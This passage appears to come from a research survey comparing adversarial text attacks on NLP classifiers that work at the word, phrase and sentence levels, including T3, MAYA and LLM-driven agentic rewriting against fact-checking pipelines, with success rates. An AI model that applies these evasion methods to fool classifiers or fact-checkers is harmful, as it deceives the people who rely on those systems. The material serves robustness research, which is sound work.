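Lei and colleagues use the same objective, the probability of the wrong class, at both the sentence and word levels. They give each level its own limit, so they don't need a common measure of how large a change is. The attack may paraphrase up to 20% of the sentences in news articles and Yelp reviews, or 60% in emails, and then replace up to 20% of the words. It stops when the wrong class reaches a probability of 0.7. It has to list the possible word replacements after the sentence stage, because paraphrasing changes which words are in the text.

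The table compares the classifiers' accuracy under this attack and under a greedy word attack that could change up to 50% of the words. Both attacks chose from the same word replacements. Accuracy on unchanged texts was between 93.1% and 99.7%.

| Victim | Texts | Sentences, then words | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | News | 35.4% | 70.5% |
| | Emails | 48.6% | 63.5% |
| | Yelp | 23.1% | 41.2% |
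| LSTM | News | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| | Emails | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| | Yelp | 30.0% | 29.2% |

The combined attack did more damage in five of the six tests, even though its limit on word changes was much lower. Part of its lead over the word attack may come from a better word search, because it also used gradients to pick five words at a time. The earlier test is better evidence that the second level helps, because rewriting sentences before changing words sharply raised the success of the word changes.

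Neither test shows that the attack divides its effort well between the levels. The attack tries synonyms only after reaching its sentence limit, so it may rewrite several sentences in a review when one synonym would have changed the classifier's prediction. The researchers also set the limits of 20% and 60% by hand for each dataset.

### Two levels in one tree

T3 (called AdvCodec in an earlier version of the paper) leaves the original text unchanged and adds one sentence. It starts from a seed sentence, such as one taken from the review. For question answering, it builds the seed from the question and a false answer, so "Who ended the series in 1989?" becomes "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989."

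A network called a tree autoencoder then turns the seed into lists of numbers. It follows the sentence's grammatical structure, which forms a tree with one word at each node. The encoder works upwards to the root, whose numbers represent the whole sentence, and the decoder works back down and writes a word at each node. T3 looks for the smallest change z* that makes the victim give the wrong answer:

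min ‖z*‖ + c × f(z + z*)

where z holds the numbers for the seed and f is the attack loss. The sentence version changes only the numbers at the root. The word version changes the numbers for every word. In the example above, the final sentence was "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and BERT answered "Donald Trump" instead of "Jonathan Powell".

T3 has one objective and one solver for two levels, but the researcher decides which version to run and where to put the added sentence, before a review or after a passage. "Word level" here means the words of the added sentence, so the attack never compares adding a sentence with replacing a word in the original.

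On five-star Yelp ratings, the word version of T3 made BERT give the chosen wrong rating for 99.0% of the reviews. In question answering, it lowered BERT's F1 score from 88.6 to 33.2, compared with 52.6 under AddSent. Unlike AddSent, T3 used gradients.

Because the two versions share almost everything else, they show what changing the level does:

| Version | BERT's accuracy on reviews | BERT's exact answers to questions | Readers' votes for better language |
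|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 36.3% | 49.1% | 65.67% |
| Word | 0.7% | 29.3% | 34.33% |

The word version did more damage, but readers preferred the language of the sentence version. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between language quality and success. An attacker who cares only about success would choose the word version, and one who needs natural sentences might choose the sentence version. The attacker can't use T3's formula to choose between them, because ‖z*‖ measures a shift at the root in the sentence version and a shift across all the words in the word version, so a value of 1 doesn't mean the same amount of change in both.

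Human accuracy on the reviews fell from 95% to 82% with either version, which suggests that some of the added sentences confused readers as well.

### MAYA's choice between words and phrases

MAYA comes closer to choosing the level by search. It works as follows:

1. Divide the sentence into its grammatical phrases. Have paraphrasing programs rewrite each phrase, and the whole sentence, one at a time. Keep versions that add no grammatical errors, and prefer those closest in meaning.
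2. Make a second set of texts by masking each word in turn.
3. Query the victim model on both sets. If any paraphrases change the answer, stop and return the one closest in meaning.
4. Otherwise, take the text with the largest drop in confidence. If it has a mask, try ten words from a masked language model in the gap and compare the best result with the paraphrases.
5. Start again from the chosen text.

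In every round, Chen and colleagues' attack chooses between changing a word, a phrase or a sentence based on how much each change lowers the model's confidence. They deliberately leave out character edits because typos make the text ungrammatical and are easy to defend against. Charmer later succeeded against spelling correctors, which weakens the second reason.

The comparison in step 4 is not quite fair, because it compares a masked text with finished paraphrases. In the invented review "Avoid this painfully slow film", "slow" had the highest deletion score but no useful synonym. MAYA would probably try ten words in place of "slow", then fall back on a paraphrase without testing a replacement for "painfully" in that round.

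MAYA also doesn't weigh the gain from a change against any penalty for making it. It discards texts with more than 8 modifications for film reviews and inference, or more than 12 for news, but the paper doesn't define whether a rewritten phrase counts as one modification or several. When a paraphrase and a masked word both change the answer, MAYA always picks the paraphrase to save queries.

The table gives success rates and average queries against BERT, with the strongest of five word-level attacks for comparison.

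| Texts | Best word-level attack | MAYA |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | BERT-Attack: 90.36%, 81 | 98.81%, 71 |
| MNLI (inference) | TextFooler: 84.70%, 96 | 91.70%, 76 |
| AG News | TextFooler: 88.70%, 216 | 93.10%, 203 |

Across three victim models and three datasets, MAYA had the highest success rate in seven of nine tests. In the other two, both against an LSTM, it tied with TextFooler and fell 0.13 points behind BERT-Attack, respectively.

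On the film reviews, MAYA succeeded on 51.90% of texts when it could rewrite phrases but not replace single words. Chen and colleagues use BERT-Attack's 90.36% as the result for words alone, so combining the levels appears to add more than 8 points. Some of that gain may come from MAYA re-ranking after every edit, which raises success even at a single level, whereas BERT-Attack follows a fixed ranking. Testing a version of MAYA limited to words would have separated the two effects.

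Running the attacks in turn might also have closed much of the gap. If the word attack and the phrase attack failed independently, trying the phrase attack on the reviews where the word attack failed would raise the combined success rate to about 95%. The real figure would probably be lower, because some reviews are hard to attack by any method.

On the film reviews, the search selected 1,535 units. About two thirds were single words, mostly adjectives, nouns and verbs. The rest were phrases and clauses, including 129 labelled as a clause or full sentence.

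Three annotators labelled 100 film reviews changed by MAYA and 100 unchanged ones. Their accuracy was 84% on the changed reviews and 88% on the originals. These results are far better than those for TextGrad, but the sample is too small to rule out a drop of 10 points or more. A text's meaning can also change when its label doesn't. In a news story about a basketball game, MAYA replaced "Allen Fieldhouse" with "the semifinals", so the story was still about sport but described a different event.

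The study also offers the best evidence for the fourth premise. Chen and colleagues used their own copy of the victim to train a second model to imitate MAYA's choices. This model reads the original text and each candidate, then predicts which candidate to pick without querying the victim itself. Against BERT on film reviews, the attack succeeded on 94.40% of texts with 18 queries on average. With an untrained version of the model, it succeeded on 74.17% with 31 queries, so much of the success came from the candidate set, and training added about 20 percentage points. When the attacker could see only labels, the trained model still reached 94.88% with 22 queries, while a genetic word attack reached 81.79% with about 7,500.

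### Language models that write the edits

A language model can produce a typo, a synonym or a new sentence on request, so it can supply candidates for every level. In earlier methods that use one this way, a person still picks the level. PromptAttack, from *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023), has separate instructions for characters, words and sentences, such as "Change at most two letters in the sentence." Each text gets only one type of edit. *FLEX* (2025), a fairness benchmark, gives GPT-3.5 instructions at the same three levels. One of the sentence-level instructions changes the intent of the question, so FLEX's output isn't always an adversarial text in the sense used here.

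*Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) uses language models to change sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. A single objective covers these larger units and balances fooling the victim model against keeping the text natural, but the balance again depends on how the two aims are weighted.

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, leave more of the choice to the model. Their targets are fact-checking systems that look up evidence and then classify a claim as true or false. The attacker sees only the verdict and has 10 queries per claim. One language model rewrites the claim, and automatic checks test whether the rewrite is fluent, stays close to the original meaning and makes the same core assertion. If the attempt fails, a second model uses the results to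 write new instructions for the first.

This attack succeeded on 19.95% to 40.34% of claims against three systems built on modern language models, and on 97.02% against an older system. Attacks that edit characters or words succeeded on at most 3.90% against the modern systems. Bethany and colleagues call that comparison asymmetric. These older attacks need probabilities, which the targets don't reveal, so the researchers had to create the texts using substitute models and then transfer them to the targets.

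Rewriting without the second model still succeeded on 14.55% to 35.92% of claims, so most of the success came from the rewriting itself. The revised instructions added about 10 percentage points against the most robust target.

The rewriting model can in principle change any unit anywhere in the claim, but its instructions are to change structure and style, and Bethany and colleagues describe the results as sentence-level rewrites. The method accepts the first rewrite that passes the checks and fools the target, without looking for the smallest change or comparing levels. Like TextAttack, it uses thresholds, so it doesn't need a common measure for edits at different levels. The choice of edit depends instead on the model's tendencies and its instructions.
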